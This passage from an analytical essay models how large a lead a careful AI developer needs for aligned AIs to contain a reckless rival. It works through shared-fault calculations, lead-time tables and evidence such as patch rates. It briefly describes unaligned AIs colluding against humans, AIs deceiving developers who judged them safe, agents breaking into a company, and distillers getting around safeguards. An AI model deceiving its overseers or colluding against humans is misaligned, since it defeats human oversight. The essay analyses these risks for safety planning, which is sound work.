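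Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the optimists' case more bluntly in January 2024, when he told TIME that the future would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said that if an AI behaved badly, by accident or by design, smarter good AIs would take it down, much as police or armies do. He wanted developers to release their AI openly so that progress would be as fast as possible and bad actors would always be behind.

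The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs wouldn't have if everyone could download powerful models. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. But the police can cope with armed citizens because they have more officers, better equipment and the support of most of the public, and good AIs would need similar advantages.

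LeCun's claim still requires a lead, because his good AIs have to be smarter than the bad ones. Open release makes such a lead hard to keep, since a bad actor can download a model the day it comes out. The good side would have to rely on having more chips, people and money, as in Christiano's 99% case. LeCun also assumes that AIs will remain subservient because humans set their goals and nobody would want to buy an AI that sought to dominate them. People who worry about unaligned AI think developers could produce one by accident.

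LeCun seems no more worried in 2026. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, published a transcript of LeCun's speech at that year's UN Open Source Week. According to Belshaw, one of its main points was that fears about AI are overblown and that regulation based on them could destroy open-source alternatives.

### Why ten defenders may be no better than one

The arguments of Christiano, Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor, and LeCun all depend on the defenders' AIs working for the defenders. Christiano makes this explicit by listing alignment first among the ways his assumption could fail. Defenders might cope with a few unaligned AIs on their own side, but only if enough of the others stayed reliable, so they need their AIs to be aligned or at least not to fail together.

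A calculation, which none of these writers made, shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a defender's AI has a hidden fault that makes it let an attack through. Ten defenders protect the same system, and any one of them can stop the attack. If their faults are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If all ten use copies of the same AI, either all of them have the fault or none do, so the chance of failure is 20%, the same as with one defender.

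AIs that are similar but not identical might share some faults. Suppose a mistake in a common training method gives all ten defenders the same fault in 5% of cases, and the rest of each AI's 20% risk is independent. The chance that all ten fail is then just over 5%. Adding a thousand more defenders trained in the same way would barely reduce it. Two defenders with completely independent faults would do better, because both would fail in only 4% of cases.

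Independence helps only when defenders can cover for one another. If each of the ten protects a different laboratory, and a break-in at any one is enough to cause a catastrophe, all ten have to succeed.

| What the defence needs | One defender | Ten with independent faults | Ten identical defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one defender can stop the attack | 20% chance of failure | 0.00001% | 20% |
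| Every defender must hold | 20% chance of failure | 89% | 20% |

More defenders improve safety when they check the same code or watch the same network, but they can reduce it when each controls something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. In that situation, ten defenders with independent faults are worse than ten identical ones, because at least one is more likely to fail.

Demski's remark about similar methods and data suggests that leading AIs could share many faults, although he didn't estimate how many. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows, and that a flaw in one popular AI model could likewise expose every product built on it. They use this to argue against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies. But having many companies won't help much if they all build on the same open model.

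Defenders can make shared failures less likely by combining defences of different kinds. An air filter has no aims that could go wrong, though an unaligned AI might design it badly or switch it off. A simple program can check a mathematical proof that software is secure, so defenders don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. In one of his more fanciful ideas, Buterin applies the principle to people with uploaded minds, who would keep a backup on Mars in a robot from a different manufacturer than their usual one.

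Diversity has drawbacks. A company that trains its AI in an unusual way may end up with a weaker one. Diversity also conflicts with Greenblatt and Larsen's hope that a leader will share an alignment method with everyone. If the method works, all the recipients are safer, but if it has an unnoticed flaw, their AIs will all have that flaw and may all miss it when they check each other's work.

AIs with different faults won't necessarily behave differently either. Two AIs might become unaligned for unrelated reasons and want unrelated things, but still see that they would both gain from helping each other against humans, as Finnveden fears.

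### Capability, preparation and sudden jumps

Even with aligned and varied AIs, defenders can't fall far behind. Buterin's personal analyst has to be nearly as capable as the AI trying to persuade the analyst's owner. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how large a gap defenders can tolerate. If public models really are only a few months behind, many defenders could stay fairly close to the most advanced developers without training their own AI, at least until a fast takeoff widened the gap.

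The defences also have to be in place beforehand. A developer can give ten thousand hospitals a new bug-finding AI in an afternoon, but the hospitals still have to repair or replace their equipment. Governments can pay for some of this work, and for ventilation and disease monitoring, before anyone has a dangerous AI.

Finally, this view requires that no developer jumps ahead alone. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said the worst case would be a single discovery that let whoever made it find all the later improvements first. He wondered whether competitors would stay close in such an unpredictable race.

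In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor say that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. They also list an August 2026 study, which found that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If that is right, AIs still need human help to make such discoveries. But the study rests on two early cases and doesn't show how long this will remain true.

A jump in efficiency could erase the 99 groups' advantage in computing power. Suppose a hundred developers each have 1% of the world's computing power, and the only reckless one finds a way to get a hundred times as much out of its chips. Its share of effective computing power rises from 1% to just over 50%. If the other 99 learn the method a month later, its share falls back to 1%, unless it has used the month to stop them.

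## One case worked through on all three views

The pessimist, middle and optimist views can all use the same simple calculation and still reach very different answers. The inputs in the illustration below are invented to suit each view, and nobody has measured them.

A careful developer reaches a dangerous level of capability *L* months before a reckless one. It holds its AI at that level for *S* months while making it safe, then needs *T* months to put defences in place with the AI's help. (*T* meant something different in the earlier calculation about delaying rivals.) Capability doubles every *D* months for both developers. The defences hold only if the defenders' AI is at least *k* times as capable as the attacker's. The attacker has the advantage if *k* is 2, for example, while an AI a quarter as capable as the attacker's is enough for defenders if *k* is 1/4.

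The careful developer has to meet two conditions, one on capability and one on time:

*L* − *S* ≥ *D* × log₂(*k*)

*L* − *S* ≥ *T*

The condition on capability is the earlier conversion formula, rearranged. The term log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings that separate the two AIs, which is 1 if *k* is 2, 3 if *k* is 8, and −2 if *k* is 1/4. The condition on time requires the defences to be ready when the reckless developer's AI arrives. The careful developer can keep improving its AI while people install the defences, so the same months count towards both conditions. The lead it needs is therefore *S* plus the larger of the two right-hand sides. If the defences already exist and don't depend on the new AI, the condition on time doesn't apply.

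| | Middle | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, months spent on safety | 4 | 1 | 120 |
| *T*, months to deploy defences | 5 | Defences already built | 5 |
| *D*, months for capability to double | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *k*, how many times more capable defenders must be | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Lead needed, in months | 9 | −7 | 125 |

On the middle view, after its safety work the developer needs four months to become twice as capable as its rival and five months to deploy the defences. Deployment takes longer, so it determines the lead the developer needs, which is nine months including the safety work.

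On the optimist view, the defenders can reach the dangerous level seven months after the reckless developer. They then spend a month on safety, which leaves them eight months behind. Capability doubles twice in that time, so their AI is a quarter as capable as the attacker's, which is enough to contain it on these inputs.

This answer depends heavily on the defences already being in place. If the defenders still needed three months of work from their aligned AI, they would need a four-month lead. Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to install many of the sensors, lamps and filters, so even his plan might not meet the optimist's assumption.

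The pessimist's developer needs a lead of more than ten years, far longer than anyone expects a company to have. It could still succeed if every rival stopped for the same ten years, because *L* would then grow as fast as *S* and the developer would need only the five months for deployment. The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* works this way. Yudkowsky would probably also reject the pessimist column's *k* of 2, since he doubts that defenders could survive an attack even with a much better AI.

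### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input of the middle case and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the middle case | Lead needed, in months |
|---|---|
| No change | 9 |
| *S* falls from 4 to 1 | 6 |
| *S* rises to 12 | 17 |
| *S* rises to 120 | 125 |
| *T* falls from 5 to 2 | 8 |
| *T* rises to 12 | 16 |
| *D* falls from 4 to 1 | 9 |
| *D* rises to 12 | 16 |
| *k* falls from 2 to 1/4 | 9 |
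| *k* rises to 8 | 16 |

Faster progress doesn't shorten the lead needed in the middle case. If capability doubles every month, the careful developer's AI will be 32 times as capable as its rival's after five months, instead of about 2.4 times. But the defences still take five months to deploy. The doubling time matters only if it is longer than five months, because the developer then has to wait for its capability advantage after the defences are ready.

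For the same reason, lowering *k* makes a difference only once the defences are in place. Without the condition on time, the middle case needs a lead of eight months. Cutting *k* to 1/4 then lowers the answer by twelve months, to −4 months, and cutting *S* to one month lowers it by three more, to the optimist's −7 months. The gap between the middle and pessimist answers comes entirely from *S*.

Changing *D* doesn't turn one view into another in this way. If capability doubles every month for everyone, the three answers are 9, −1 and 125 months. If it doubles every year, they are 16, −23 and 132 months. The optimist's answer changes most, which helps explain why Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about aligned AIs six months behind. On the optimist's inputs, defenders can survive a six-month lag if capability doubles every four months, but not if it doubles every month.

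A developer won't know *S* in advance. Suppose it thinks the safety work is equally likely to take 1, 4, 12 or 120 months, and the other inputs are those of the middle case. A six-month lead then gives it a 25% chance of having enough time, a nine-month lead 50%, and a seventeen-month lead 75%. The chance stays at 75% until the total lead exceeds ten years.

### Evidence that should change the inputs

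The lead is the easiest input to observe, although most estimates compare countries. Epoch, which tracks AI progress, estimates from public release dates that Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this estimate and adds two months, because American companies often keep their best models unreleased for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The middle case requires a nine-month lead, so the adjusted estimate is just enough and Epoch's is two months short.

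The estimate of *L* should be higher if rivals lose access to chips or to the leader's models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that China's estimated lag of three to six months could grow to nine for both reasons. A crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, could slow Chinese progress. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round the safeguards, and anyone using its models for programming can still see many of the actions the models take.

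*L* can also depend on *S*. The same article estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. When the leader slows down, a rival that follows its work has less to copy and slows down too. Suppose each month the careful developer spends on safety also delays its rival by half a month. Four months of safety work would then shrink the lead by only two months, and the middle case would need a starting lead of seven months instead of nine. A rival that relies on its own research would not slow down in this way.

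The conditions also limit how long a developer can delay. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's limit, which Qian quotes, is the lead itself, because a country that slows down by more than its lead will fall behind. Containment sets a stricter limit. With a seven-month lead and the middle view's other inputs, the developer can spend only two months on safety, because it needs the other five to deploy defences.

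The most useful evidence about *S* would come from tests in which one team trains an AI to hide its aims and another team tries to uncover them. If the second team kept succeeding as the AIs became more capable, a reader could lower *S*. If a developer found that an AI it had judged safe had been deceiving it, *S* should rise, perhaps by years.

*T* should change with the speed of repairs outside AI companies, and Project Glasswing provides some evidence of that speed. Anthropic began the project in April 2026 to let organisations that secure critical software use its Claude Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's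 *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that developers had released just over 9,300 patches.

At that pace, repairing 33,000 serious flaws would take about 21 months, even if every patch fixed one of them and nobody found any more. With *T* at 21, the middle case would need a 25-month lead. The true pace is uncertain because the figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic also thinks the number of flaws is at least five times higher.

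A narrower count is less encouraging. The security company VulnCheck reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic itself had reported by November were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. Less than a fifth of the findings were public, so outsiders may not be able to see some fixes. But the volunteers and companies that maintain software also have to check each report, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 as not real vulnerabilities.

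Repairs that developers finish before anyone has a dangerous AI don't use up any of the lead. The flaws may also matter less than one would expect from their number. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. But an unaligned AI might make much more use of them, and *T* also has to cover biology and other kinds of defence.

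The measure to watch for *D* is how long the cost of a given piece of AI work, especially research on AI, takes to halve. In the middle case, evidence that this time had risen to a year would add seven months to the answer, while evidence that it had fallen below four months would not change it.

Realistic contests between attacking and defending AIs could show what *k* should be. If defenders repeatedly held out with much weaker models, *k* would be below 1. The problems Byrnes describes, such as owners who hesitate to trust their own AI, would push it above 1, so the contests would have to include human approval and legal limits. Hugging Face recovered from OpenAI's agents with the help of a public model, which is a small reason to lower *k* for recovery, but not for preventing a break-in, since the agents did get in.

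### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that capability grows steadily, so it leaves out the sudden discovery that Buterin described to 80,000 Hours as the worst case. In the middle case, the careful developer's AI is about 2.4 times as capable as its rival's when the rival's AI arrives, and the minimum is twice as capable. A new method that made the rival's AI 20% more capable would reduce the ratio to about that minimum.

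The calculation also stops when the first reckless developer arrives. If ongoing safety work slows the careful developer by 10%, its remaining lead shrinks by a month every ten months. In the middle case, the careful developer has five months of lead left and needs four to stay twice as capable, so it falls below four after ten months. To stay above four for two years, it would have to start with a lead of 10.4 months.

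More reckless developers will probably arrive during those two years. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the defences, the chance that at least one out of ten succeeds is about 40%.

Finally, *k* is a comparison of how capable the AIs are, and using it assumes that the defenders' AIs are on the defenders' side. With the earlier 20% chance of a shared fault, the chance of success can't exceed 80%, however long the lead.

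### Mistakes to avoid

Most of the ways to misuse this calculation involve putting in the wrong lead.

- The rival that matters is the nearest reckless developer, which may not be Chinese. If an American company two months behind is reckless, *L* is 2, and the middle case is seven months short. The reckless developer might also be someone who has never trained a large model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most of the leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so a careless user could take one and retrain it.

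- The careful developer may not be the leader. If a reckless company is three months ahead, *L* is −3. The middle case is then twelve months short, although the optimist's defences would still hold.

- Theft can shorten the lead at any time. If thieves copy the AI a month after it reaches the dangerous level and can run it straight away, *L* is 1, however far behind they were before. It is worst if this happens during the *S* months, before the AI is safe.

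- Safety costs should come out of the lead only once. A developer with a nine-month lead that has already spent four months on safety has five left, and shouldn't subtract *S* again. The same applies to published estimates. A gap that someone measured after OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 already includes most of the ground those pauses cost.

- A lead that a scenario assumes is not a lead that its author considers sufficient. Karnofsky's *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* simply assumes a lead of six months to two years for Magma, his imaginary company. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* extends his scenario. One of its two authors gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%. They also estimated that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change it by only about 3% and 0.4% respectively,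 in relative terms. If they are right, even a developer with plenty of time might not gain much safety from it.
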